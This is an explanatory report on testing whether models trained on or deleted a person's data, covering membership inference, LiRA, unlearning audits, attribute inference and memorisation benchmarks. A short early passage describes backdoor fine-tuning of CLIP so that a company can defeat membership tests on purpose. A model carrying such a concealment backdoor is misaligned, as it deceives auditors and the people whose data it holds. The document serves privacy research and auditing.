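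A model can do better than chance by guessing a name from the person's appearance, because names vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Hintersdorf and colleagues built their list of candidates by combining common American first names and surnames. If the woman looks Korean and hers is the only Korean name on such a list, the model might choose it without having been trained on images of her. The researchers recommend candidate names that are culturally similar to the real one, which would reduce this problem. The tester should also crop out any name badge or caption.

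Other people's captions can also lead to a wrong conclusion. If a friend posted a photograph of the woman with her name, the model may have learned to link her name and face from that. The test result would correctly indicate that the training data included a named picture of her, but she would be wrong to conclude that the company had kept her own forty. The controlled experiment largely ruled this out because the makers of the main training set had replaced people's names in its captions with words such as "actor". A company that trains on ordinary web pages does not have this safeguard.

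A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the attack usually misses people with only one named photograph in the training data. A company can also produce a negative result on purpose. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP for a few minutes so that it treated a person's name like the words "a person". This defeats the attack without removing anything from the training data.

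### The missing false-positive rate

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that their attack could be used by people as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no membership test of this kind can give convincing evidence that a large commercial model was trained on particular data, because nobody can establish how often the test would give a false positive.

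The rate that matters is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim A(R)}[\,T(f, x) \in S\,]$$

where x is the woman's data, A(R) is training without them, T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that counts as positive. In words, it is the share of models trained without her data that the test would flag anyway. To measure it, someone has to train such models, and an outsider has neither the training set nor the money.

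Testers usually substitute an easier method, in which they keep the one model they have and count how often the test flags other people who are known to be outsiders. Zhang and colleagues object that this measures a different quantity. In their example, adapted here to faces, the woman's photographs happen to cluster tightly in half of all models trained without her, and no other outsider's photographs ever do. A tester who checks a thousand other outsiders will report a false-positive rate of zero, although the rate for her is 50 per cent.

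The known outsiders may also differ from the person in question. Researchers who study text models often use articles published after a model's training ended, since the model cannot have trained on them. But those articles mention later events, which alone may make a model respond to them differently. The pose and quality results are examples of the same problem in photographs. Choosing articles from just before and just after the end of training reduces the difference, but the test then covers only a short period. The developer may also have collected its data from that source much earlier.

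A third approach compares the published data with unpublished alternatives. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A developer then trains a model on web pages but leaves out every excerpt from the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. A tester who took this as proof that the model was trained on the books would be wrong. Publishing the books led other people to write about Harry Potter, much as posting a photograph with a name can lead friends to post more.

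Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Random canaries.** The owner picks a meaningless marker at random from a long list and publishes it with the data. Later, the owner checks how highly the model ranks that marker among all those on the list. If the model never trained on it, the chance that it ranks in the top k of N is at most k/N.
- **Watermarks.** The owner hides a faint random signal in the data before publishing them, then tests the model for traces of it.
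- **Data extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

A canary could work with a model like CLIP. Before posting any pictures, the woman would choose one of 1,000 invented surnames at random and caption her photographs with it. If a model later ranked that surname first for her face, the chance of this happening by accident would be at most 1 in 1,000, provided nobody else had used the name for her and she had fixed the test in advance. But she has to do this before the company collects the pictures, so it can't help with photographs she posted years ago. Extraction won't help with a face matcher, which returns lists of numbers, not pictures.

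The argument is weaker if the company cooperates. Zhang and colleagues agree that membership tests are sound when the tester controls the training and can repeat it with and without the data. Retraining one of the largest commercial models to settle one person's complaint is not feasible, but Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 face matchers for a single study. A regulator with access to a company's training set could have several matchers retrained without the woman's images and measure the false-positive rate for her directly.

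A regulator with that much access could also search the training set for her face. An outsider can sometimes do the same, if the company used a public collection and the outsider can find out which one. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used face matchers' embeddings to identify which collection of computer-generated faces each matcher had trained on, and were right for all 11 models they tested. They also identified the collection of real faces behind the generator in 54.5 per cent of cases.

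Searching can also produce far more false positives than the auditor expects. Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in IJB-C, a standard test set, although WebFace42M's makers had reported removing them. They set the threshold to flag only 0.1 per cent of people known to be absent, which should have meant three or four false flags among 3,567 people. The search flagged 510. The researchers looked at 100 of these, could judge only 58, and estimated that about 69 per cent of the flags were right. At that rate, roughly 160 of the 510 people were flagged wrongly.

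One reason is that more than a third of the flags pointed to training pictures with no visible face, such as blank or badly blurred crops, which resemble many things. The search also tried up to eight photographs of each person in IJB-C but only one of each person used to set the threshold, so the IJB-C people had more chances of an accidental match. Anyone flagged in such a search has good reason to ask to see the matching training picture.

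## Can membership inference tell whether deletion worked?

Researchers also use membership inference to check unlearning. After running an unlearning algorithm on a model, they test whether an attacker can tell images in the forget set from similar images the model never trained on. This avoids the main weakness of testing whether the model still recognises a deleted image, which is that a model retrained without the woman's photographs will often recognise her anyway. Such a model will recognise other people outside its training set about as often, because what it learned from the retain set helps it equally with both groups. The attacker therefore can't tell the groups apart from residual recognition alone.

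### The forget-versus-unseen test

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, describe the test as a game:

1. The tester trains a model and runs the unlearning algorithm to remove a forget set.
2. The tester flips a coin to decide whether to pick an image from the forget set or one of the same kind that the model never trained on.
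3. The attacker receives the image and the unlearned model, and guesses which kind of image it is.

The attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can train other models on similar data. If unlearning produced the same range of models as retraining, even the best attacker could only guess and would be right half the time.

The simplest attacks apply one rule to every image, such as "the model trained on this if its confidence is above 0.8". A score below 50 per cent on such a test can reveal that images were deleted, though it may look like a sign of especially thorough deletion. Suppose an unlearning method pushes the model's confidence on all forty of the woman's photographs close to zero. The rule flags none of them, but it flags 16 of 40 unseen photographs, on which the model behaves normally. It is right about only 24 of the 80, or 30 per cent. An attacker who reverses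 every answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and also learns that someone probably asked for the woman's photographs to be deleted.

Hayes and colleagues saw something similar in a language model that had memorised 100 random strings of characters. Their attack was least accurate after two passes of unlearning. Its accuracy then rose, and by the tenth pass it was back to its level before unlearning. They attribute this to over-unlearning, which makes the model's errors on the deleted examples so large that the examples stand out.

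The two groups of images also have to match, because differences in pose or quality can look like evidence of membership. The same problem arises in tests of whether a company used someone's photographs.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A membership inference test can be more accurate if it uses a separate cut-off for each image, because some images are easy for any model and others are hard. Suppose a model's score on an easy photograph is 5 if the model never trained on the photograph, and 6 if it trained on the photograph and then unlearned it. For a hard photograph, the scores are 0 and 1. No single cut-off classifies all four cases correctly, but separate cut-offs of 5.5 and 0.5 do.

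The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) works out a separate rule for each image. To test one photograph, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, some with the photograph and some without it.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the photograph and another to the scores of those trained without it.
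4. Compute the score of the model under test and see which curve makes that score more likely.

To test unlearning, Hayes and colleagues changed the first group to models that had trained on the photograph and then unlearned it. If o is the score of the model under test, the probability that the photograph was in the forget set is

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

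Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at o. The first curve, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, describes the models that unlearned the photograph, and the second describes those that were never trained on it. The formula assumes the two cases were equally likely to begin with.

Suppose the models that unlearned the woman's photograph average 3.0, those that never had it average 2.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The company's model has a confidence of 0.94 on the photograph, which converts to 2.75. The first curve is about 2.7 times as high as the second at that point, so there is a 73 per cent probability that the model once trained on the photograph. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the probability would always be 50 per cent.

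### How much average-case attacks miss

Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the training pictures. They made 40 unlearned versions of each model, each time removing a different random set of 200 pictures from one category, for a total of 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to fit the curves, with 128 models for each curve, and attacked the other half.

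Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 per cent of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the best attack that used one rule for all pictures was right less than 55 per cent of the time, which looks close to complete deletion because guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. But LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the one-rule attack scored 54 per cent, LiRA would score between 58 and 62 per cent.

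With every method, some deleted pictures became easier to identify after unlearning. An algorithm usually stops when the forget set as a whole looks right, but it unlearns some examples faster than others, so it may have unlearned some pictures too much and others too little.

The results for language models were worse. Hayes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on invented private facts and false answers, then tried to remove them. LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80 per cent on either kind of data.

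These are averages over many models, but a company usually has only one. To see how much luck matters, Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same picture and differed only in the order of their minibatches. On average, LiRA gave a probability above 90 per cent that the picture had been in the training data. Yet for ten of the models, it wrongly classified the picture as never having been in the data. A company could therefore pass the test by chance with an algorithm that usually fails it.

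The attack that needs less computation can still help a developer choose between unlearning methods, because it ranked them in much the same order as LiRA did.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A membership inference attack can fail because it is weak, so its failure doesn't prove that deletion worked. LiRA may be weak against some unlearning methods because it assumes that scores follow bell curves, while unlearning can produce scores with two separate peaks. A tester should at least show that the attack worked before deletion. This check matters most for face matchers trained on many people, because membership is hard to detect in them even before any photographs are deleted.

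An attack can also fail because the deleted image closely resembles others in the training set, so the attack couldn't detect its membership even before deletion. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) examined five CIFAR-10 images with duplicates in the training set. Removing one or two duplicates of each raised LiRA's advantage on these images by an average of 42 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

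Photographs of the woman taken seconds apart would presumably mask each other's effect on the model in the same way. If the company deleted one and missed the rest, LiRA would find little difference between models trained with and without the deleted one, so the tester might report success even though the model had trained on nearly the same picture. A test that applies the same rule to every image could make the opposite error. The remaining copies would make the model unusually confident on the deleted photograph, so that photograph could look like a training image even after exact retraining. The result would wrongly suggest that the retraining had failed, but it would still be a good reason to search for copies.

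### Removing some images exposes others

Carlini and colleagues also found that a picture safe from attack today may not stay safe. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily LiRA could detect each of the dataset's 50,000 training pictures. Then they removed the 5,000 pictures that were easiest to detect and repeated the measurement on the rest.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 pictures, LiRA originally detected 1.5 per cent of all training pictures, but only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 that were to stay. One would expect the rate for those 45,000 to remain about 0.1 per cent after the others were removed, but it rose to 0.6 per cent. Carlini and colleagues call this the Privacy Onion Effect because removing the outer layer of exposed pictures exposed another layer underneath.

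The most likely explanation for the result is that a fairly unusual picture is hard to single out while even stranger ones like it remain. For the ten pictures that the removal exposed most, LiRA's advantage rose by 38 points, and removing just 25 carefully chosen pictures for each of them produced 22 of those points. The smaller dataset does not explain the result, because removing 5,000 random pictures changed almost nothing. Measurement noise does not explain it either, because two separate sets of 100,000 models gave nearly identical scores.

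Suppose a membership test doesn't detect the woman's photograph in stage make-up because the training set also contains another performer in similar make-up. If that performer later asks for deletion and the company retrains the model, the woman's photograph may become detectable. The result of a membership test therefore applies only to the training set used at the time. Someone could exploit this by requesting deletions chosen to expose her.

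Approximate unlearning can more directly harm the people whose images remain in the training data. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, NegGrad+ made membership easier to detect for nearly 70 per cent of the retained pictures in the category they tested. They suggest this happens because many methods train the model further on the retained data, which encourages memorisation. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) compares the loss of protection to that of someone hiding in a crowd as others leave.

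### Failed attacks mistaken for forgetting

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that testers misread failed attacks. An ordinary attack learns to separate training images from unseen ones. An unlearned image may resemble neither, because the unlearning algorithm has changed how the model represents it. The attack must still classify it as one or the other, and testers count every "unseen" result as a success for unlearning.

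Sun and colleagues support this with a theorem showing that the upper limit on an attack's error rises as the unlearned images become less like the images the attack was trained on. A higher limit means only that the error could be larger, so their experiments matter more than the theorem. Hayes and colleagues' version of LiRA avoids part of the problem by training the attack on unlearned images, but it requires many extra models.

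The alternative that Sun and colleagues propose needs no extra models. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture:

$$F_u \approx (1-\rho)\,F_m + \rho\,F_n$$

$F_u$, $F_m$ and $F_n$ are the ranges of features that the model gives to deleted, retained and unseen images. The method finds the share ρ, between 0 and 1, that makes the two sides most alike. To simplify, suppose there is only one feature, and it averages 10 for retained images, 2 for unseen images and 4 for deleted images. Then ρ is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75 per cent.

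A retrained model should score 100 per cent, because it never trained on the deleted images. The better of the two versions of the method gave retrained models between 90 and 94 per cent, and LiRA gave them between 84 and 90 per cent in the main tests. A score of 90 per cent therefore doesn't indicate incomplete deletion. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-100 deleted, a ResNet-18 model scored 89.8 per cent after retraining, 76.3 per cent after SCRUB and 63.0 per cent after further training on the retained images alone.

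The method takes seconds, whereas training a single comparison model for LiRA took about 41 minutes. But it needs about 200 deleted images for a stable answer, and the woman has forty. It can also miss over-unlearning. If the deleted images in the simplified example averaged −5, they would be unlike both other groups, but the closest allowed value of ρ would be 100 per cent.

Another recent method checks whether the unlearned model is closer to the original model or to a retrained one. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, explains that tests which look for any difference from a retrained model can fail even a second retrained model, because changing the minibatch size alone alters the outputs. In the underlying paper, *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), the new test failed three unlearning methods every time (further training on the retained data,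 pruning and SSD) and never failed a retrained model.

Assigning random labels to the forget set also passed the test, although Niu and colleagues found that this left a model far less accurate on deleted pictures than a retrained model. The experiments differ, and Ribero used simplified versions of the methods. Still, requiring a model to be closer to a retrained model than to the original is lenient, because it can be far from both.

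### From attack success to a bound on ε

An attack can also test the ε in the formal definition of unlearning. With δ set to zero, no result may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely among unlearned models as among retrained ones, or the other way round. If the attack flags a share p of unlearned models and a share q of retrained models, then

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

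Suppose an attack flags 60 per cent of unlearned models and 3 per cent of retrained ones. Then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A company that claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because that would allow the first rate to be at most about 2.7 times the second. An auditor can only estimate both rates from a limited number of models, so they lower the bound to allow for sampling error.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) get more evidence from each model by testing many images at once. For their main tests on CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 images. In each run, they trained a model on a random half of these plus the rest of the data, then unlearned that half. The auditor then examined the model, picked the 3,000 images it was most confident about, and guessed which half each came from. Random guessing would get about 1,500 right. A theorem converts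 the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95 per cent confidence, and more correct guesses give a higher bound.

The heuristic methods, which come without a proof, did badly. Raising the model's error on the forget set had a bound of 79.5, and further training on the retain set had a bound of 81.5. A third method, which estimates the effect of the deleted data from the curvature of the loss, had a bound of 142.5. This method has a proof, but only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof did not apply to the model tested.

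Two methods whose proofs cover neural networks, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, had very small bounds. Model clipping repeatedly limits the size of the parameters and adds random noise before training further on the retain set. Its bound was about zero at every setting. Rewind-to-delete also adds noise.

The bound of 80 applies to the deletion of about 2,250 images together. Divided equally among them, it is less than 0.04 per image, or a difference of about 4 per cent in probability. The bound is strong evidence against a claim about the whole deletion, but it does not show that any one person's photographs still affect the model much.

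An audit of this kind can refute a claimed ε but cannot prove one. A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't rule out any value, because a better attack might succeed. For example, the proof for model clipping at its loosest setting guaranteed only that ε was at most 100,000, which is practically no guarantee, yet the audit's lower bound was still about zero. Either the method deletes far better than the proof guarantees, or the attack failed to detect what remained of the deleted data.

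The bound also depends on the data. For the method that raises the model's error on the forget set, it was 79.5 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays. A company that published only the second result would mislead readers about the method.

Even a refutation may not hold, because the theorem covers only δ = 0. Many certified methods have guarantees with a small δ above zero, which allows rare exceptions. Such a method could exceed its stated ε in this audit and still meet its guarantee. The audit also tests only the algorithm, which the auditor has to run dozens of times. It does not show that the company ran that algorithm on the woman's photographs, and a company might forge the record of doing so.

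### What an audit can reveal about other people

Many audits need only the model's answers to the auditor's queries. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, argue that these audits can expose people who never asked for deletion. They consider a company that makes only part of the change unlearning requires, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about who else is in the training data. Queries that detect the leftover influence of deleted images also tend to detect retained images that affected the model in a similar way.

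Apart from some error terms, their main result is

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')$$

The auditor passes an incomplete deletion with probability α and fails a complete one with probability α′. β is the auditor's advantage in telling whether a particular retained example was in the training data, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. κ is larger if that example changed the model's parameters in a similar direction to the deleted data and by a similar amount.

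Suppose both error rates are 5 per cent and κ is 0.2. Then β is at least 0.18, so the auditor can correctly guess whether the example was in the training data at least 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, κ reached about 0.2 for the most exposed retained examples when the forget set was up to a tenth of the data. For most other examples it was close to zero. With faces, the person most exposed by an audit of the woman's deletion might be her sister or a close look-alike, though nobody seems to have tested this.

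The auditor could avoid the leak by choosing queries that reveal nothing about the retained examples, but would need to know those examples to choose such queries. Adding noise to the model's answers hides information about the deleted and retained examples equally, and the auditor can offset the noise by sending more queries.

The proof assumes a convex loss, so it covers models such as logistic regression but not neural networks. For neural networks, Tang and colleagues rely on experiments with 128 networks trained on shopping records and 32 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. As the auditor made more queries, it got better at catching incomplete unlearning and at identifying retained examples. Even for convex models, they take the result to show that a leak exists, not how large it is. The effect of any one example shrinks as the training set grows, so a few queries to a face matcher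 trained on millions of photographs might reveal very little about anyone, and might not show whether the company had kept the woman's forty photographs.

### How to read a result

| Test result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack with one rule for all images scores about 50% | On average, the model treats deleted and unseen images alike | Whether some images still stand out, and whether the attack worked before deletion |
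| LiRA scores about 50% | This attack finds no trace of the deleted images | Stronger attacks, near-copies that hide a trace, and the effect of later deletions |
| Either attack scores well above 50% | The model treats deleted and unseen images differently | Whether the cause is leftover influence, over-unlearning, remaining copies or badly matched images |
| Either attack scores well below 50% | The model treats deleted images differently, probably because of over-unlearning | Whether any of their influence remains |
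| Lower bound on ε is above the claimed value | The claim is false for that algorithm and data, if it promised δ = 0 | How much of a trace any one person's images left |
| Lower bound on ε is about zero | The audit found no evidence against the claim | Whether the true ε is much larger |

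## What can checks based on a person's attributes show?

A tester can also check a deletion by asking the model about the person, such as how old she is, where she lives or whether she takes medication. The tester counts each correct answer as something the model has kept. This looks like stronger evidence than membership inference, because a correct answer about her health seems to come straight from her records.

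But a model can often impute such answers, as with p0's health in Bogen and colleagues' example. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in the retain set who resemble the woman in age, job and district are married. If a tester asks about 100 such deleted people and the model gets 80 right, the tester has learned nothing about whether it kept their records, because answering "married" every time would do as well. If the model got 86 right, only the extra six would need explaining, and luck alone would produce a score of 86 or more a little under one time in ten.

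The check is weaker still for a face matcher, which trains on photographs labelled by identity, without ages or diagnoses. If a tester reads the woman's age from her embedding, that information comes from how she looks in the photograph the tester just supplied.

### Guessing with and without the model

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much a model adds to this kind of guessing. They used two tables of personal records instead of photographs, one with 925,128 Texas hospital records and the other with about 1.7 million US census records. For each table, they trained a small neural network on 50,000 records. The hospital network predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the census network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000.

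The attacker knows every attribute of a person in the training set except one, such as race. In the usual attack, the attacker fills in each possible value in turn, gives the completed record to the model, and keeps the value that makes the model most confident in the correct prediction. The imputation attacker trains a separate network on other people's records to predict the missing value from the known attributes, without using the model under attack.

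The best attack on the model guessed race in the census data correctly 83 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for imputation and 78 per cent for always guessing the most common race. That attack combined the model's confidence with imputation, but an attack using the model's confidence alone was right 6 per cent of the time.

Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans also had each attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 hospital patients in the training set. About 28 per cent of patients were Hispanic, so about 28 of 100 random picks would be right. The table shows how many of each attacker's 100 picks were right.

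| Other people's records the attacker has | Imputation, no model | Imputation plus the model's outputs | Imputation plus the model's inner values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

The last column is the exception to the rule that attribute inference is just imputation. An attacker who can see inside the model finds the ten neurons whose activity is most closely associated with being Hispanic, then checks how active they are for each patient. With 50 records to learn from, this attacker was right half the time, while imputation did worse than random picking. The attacker also identified Hispanic patients whom imputation missed even with 5,000 records. On average, 76 patients were rated unlikely to be Hispanic by imputation but very likely based on the neurons, and about 39 of them were Hispanic.

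Jayaraman and Evans deleted those 39 records and retrained the model, and about 23 of the 39 patients were still exposed. Another 11 patients, who had not been exposed before, now were. The retrained model could not have memorised the 23 patients' records, because they were not in its training data, so the exposure must have come from patterns in other patients' records.

It is harder to say why the other 15 or so were no longer exposed. Deletion may have protected them, but retraining changes the neurons even when nothing is deleted, and the researchers had chosen these patients for their extreme scores in the first model. Retraining with all 39 patients still in the training data would show how much of the change was due to chance.

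They also compared people inside and outside the training set. The neurons alone gave 49 correct picks out of 100 for patients in the training set and 48 for patients outside it. But this comparison used models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. That should make the results for the two groups nearly equal, so the deletion experiment is better evidence about ordinary models.

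### Attackers without good population data

Imputation did well in these experiments when the attacker had thousands of records from the same population as the training data. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argue in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that real attackers seldom have such records. A hospital's patients, for example, may differ from any public sample, both overall and within particular groups.

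They tested this on Adult, an older census dataset, where about half the people in the training data had the attribute the attacker wanted to guess. They gave the imputation attacker reference records in which only 10 or 20 per cent of people had it. Imputation then did worse than two attacks on the model, which were right about 70 per cent of the time. Giving the imputation attacker up to 5,000 reference records did not help.

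Their stronger attack targets the groups that the model exposes most. The attacker changes the hidden attribute in each record, measures how the model's confidence shifts, and focuses on groups where the pattern of shifts suggests a strong link between the attribute and the model's prediction. In the most exposed tenth of the Adult data, this attack was right about 87 per cent of the time. Imputation with mismatched reference data was right 69 per cent of the time in the tenth it selected, and imputation with ideal data was right 78 per cent of the time.

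A model can expose people even if it has memorised nothing about them individually. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether releasing a model puts people at risk, the tester should compare what a realistic attacker could infer with the model and without it. Kabir and colleagues have the better baseline for this. A test of whether a deletion worked should instead compare the model with one trained without the person's record. If the model exposes nurses because of a pattern among nurses, deleting one nurse's record will leave the pattern in place. Jayaraman and Evans note that the cause makes no difference to the person harmed, but that people can't prevent this kind of inference by withholding their own data.

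### Recovering a picture from its background

A tester can also ask about the contents of a deleted picture, and use a second model to measure how much of the answer is guesswork. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed such a test for self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels. Many of these models learn to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. If a picture shows a black swan on a lake, training pulls the embedding of a patch of water towards the embedding of the swan. The test checks whether the patch of water alone now leads back to the swan:

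1. Take three sets of pictures from ImageNet, A, B and a public set, with no test picture in more than one of them. Train one model on A and another on B in the same way.
2. Choose a picture from A and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap the main object.
3. Embed this piece with the first model, find the 100 public pictures with the nearest embeddings, and take their most common label as a guess at the object.
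4. Do the same with the second model, which never trained on the picture.
5. Subtract the second model's accuracy from the first's.

Two pictures of dams show why the second model is needed. In one, the background piece included some of the concrete structure, and both models retrieved dams. In the other, the background piece showed only water. The first model still retrieved dams, but the second retrieved things commonly found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. Any model could learn from other pictures that concrete suggests a dam, but not that plain water does, so the first model had presumably memorised the link between that patch of water and that dam.

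With a training method called VICReg, the most confident 1 per cent of the model's guesses were right nearly 95 per cent of the time. That figure includes easy pictures, so to count memorised ones, Meehan and colleagues looked for pictures that only the first model got right. These made up more than 15 per cent of the training pictures they tested. But the second model was the only one to be right for just under 5 per cent, which can only be luck. Assuming the first model was equally lucky, they concluded that it had memorised at least 10 per cent of the pictures.

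The result depends heavily on how the model was trained. In the most confident fifth of each model's guesses, the gap between the two models ranged from 8 to 33 points, depending on the training method. For VICReg, the gap tripled between 250 and 1,000 passes over the data. It barely changed as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, whereas the trace of membership in face matchers fades as more people are added. Most of VICReg's memorisation was in its last layers, which developers often discard before using a model, much as they discard a face matcher's classification head.

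Meehan and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so they did not test whether a model can identify a person from a background. To adapt the test to the woman's case, a tester could give the unlearned model a crop of the wall behind her in a deleted photograph and see whether it retrieves pictures like hers more often than a model retrained without her. The crop would not include her face, so the model could not rely on what it had learned from similar faces.

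Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the idea to models trained on pictures with captions. As *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes it, the tester has the model use a training picture's caption to retrieve similar public pictures, then checks whether they contain objects that were in the original but not in its caption. The tester repeats this with a reference model that never trained on the picture, and the gap between the two models' results measures memorisation. Jayaraman and colleagues found that models retain objects beyond what correlation explains. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that the method considers only objects and so misses other things a model might memorise, such as how the objects are arranged.

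Training a second model is impractical for the largest systems. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the correlations in simpler ways that need no retraining. Their different estimates gave very similar totals, and publicly available models typically had memorised less than similar models trained on part of the same data. Agreement on totals is enough for comparing models, but the estimates may still disagree about individual pictures, and a person checking her own deletion would need them to agree about hers.

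There is also some doubt about what the déjà vu test measures. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared it with another memorisation score on models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. These models memorised much more than other self-supervised models according to the déjà vu test, but less according to the other score. The paper suggests that this training creates strong links between backgrounds and objects, which inflate the déjà vu result. This explanation seems incomplete, because the test's subtraction should cancel any link that both of its models learn.

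### Sixty invented people

Researchers can control what a model knows about a person by inventing the person. In September 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, introduced IDUnlearn-Bench, which has 60 synthetic people. Each has about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents, and 25 written attributes. The researchers taught these people to six vision-language models with 10,050 direct questions and answers, and then used unlearning methods to remove one or five of them. They tested the results with 4,860 other questions, which fall into four families:

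- **Attribute access** gives a name, face or fingerprint and asks for a fact, such as an address.
- **Identity access** gives a fact, document or picture and asks whose it is.
- **Identity binding** asks whether two items belong to the same person.
- **Identity reconstruction** requires the model to combine clues, for instance to name someone's friend.

The table gives the percentage of questions about the five deleted people that Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the larger models, answered correctly. The last column covers attribute questions about the other 55 people. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set. The two MMUN methods change only selected parameters, in either the language or the vision part of the model, and R2MU disrupts the model's internal representations.

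| Model | Attributes | Identity | Binding | Reconstruction | Attributes of retained people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never trained on these people | 8.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Trained on all 60 | 98.6 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| After gradient ascent | 91.9 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| After MMUN, language part | 14.3 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 64.0 |
| After MMUN, vision part | 19.5 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 31.1 | 62.8 |
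| After R2MU | 8.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 8.2 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A model that had never encountered these fictitious people still answered 29 per cent of the reconstruction questions correctly. Some answers are easy to guess, and the scoring is generous, since a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. If the records use the words "male" and "female", for example, the response "female" would count as correct for a man because it contains "male".

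After MMUN on the language part, the model answered 33 per cent of the reconstruction questions and 14 per cent of the attribute questions. Sun and colleagues cite this as evidence that a person can still be recovered through relationships between people after direct questions fail. But the untrained model scored only 4.4 points lower on reconstruction questions and 6.2 points lower on attribute questions. There are 45 reconstruction questions about the five people, so 4.4 points is two questions.

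The results on the 4-billion-parameter version of the model support the paper's claim much better. There the same method left reconstruction at 75.6 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for the untrained model, although attribute access had fallen from 98.6 to 44.8 per cent. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a different model, it left reconstruction at 13.3 per cent. A tester who saw only that figure might call it a small residue, but the version that had never been trained on these people scored 62.2 per cent.

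Even the untrained model may set the floor too low. It wasn't trained on the other 55 people either, so it can't have learned what a typical profile looks like. Of the 60 people, 41 have "None" recorded as their medication, and a model trained on the retain set would learn to give that answer. After the MMUN methods, models could still supply a deleted person's medication by at least one route in 99 per cent of cases, their gender in every case, and their ID number in only 31 per cent. The medication and gender figures could be almost entirely imputation, but the ID figure is much better evidence of leftover knowledge because nobody else's data contain that number.

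Suppressing a direct answer can also leave a model able to answer the reverse question. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of a person and an attribute that the trained models had answered correctly in both directions. After MMUN was applied to the language part, the 8-billion-parameter model could give the attribute for the person in 4 per cent of cases, but could name the person from the attribute in 60 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, could no longer answer any of the reverse questions, but could still answer the direct question for 20 per cent of the pairs.

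### Why the binding score can mislead

Results on the binding questions are hard to interpret because the right answer is always "yes". Every pair of items in the questions belongs to one person, so a model that says "yes" to everything scores 100 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 questions before it had been taught anything about the 60 people. Sun and colleagues therefore leave the LLaVA models out of their conclusions about binding.

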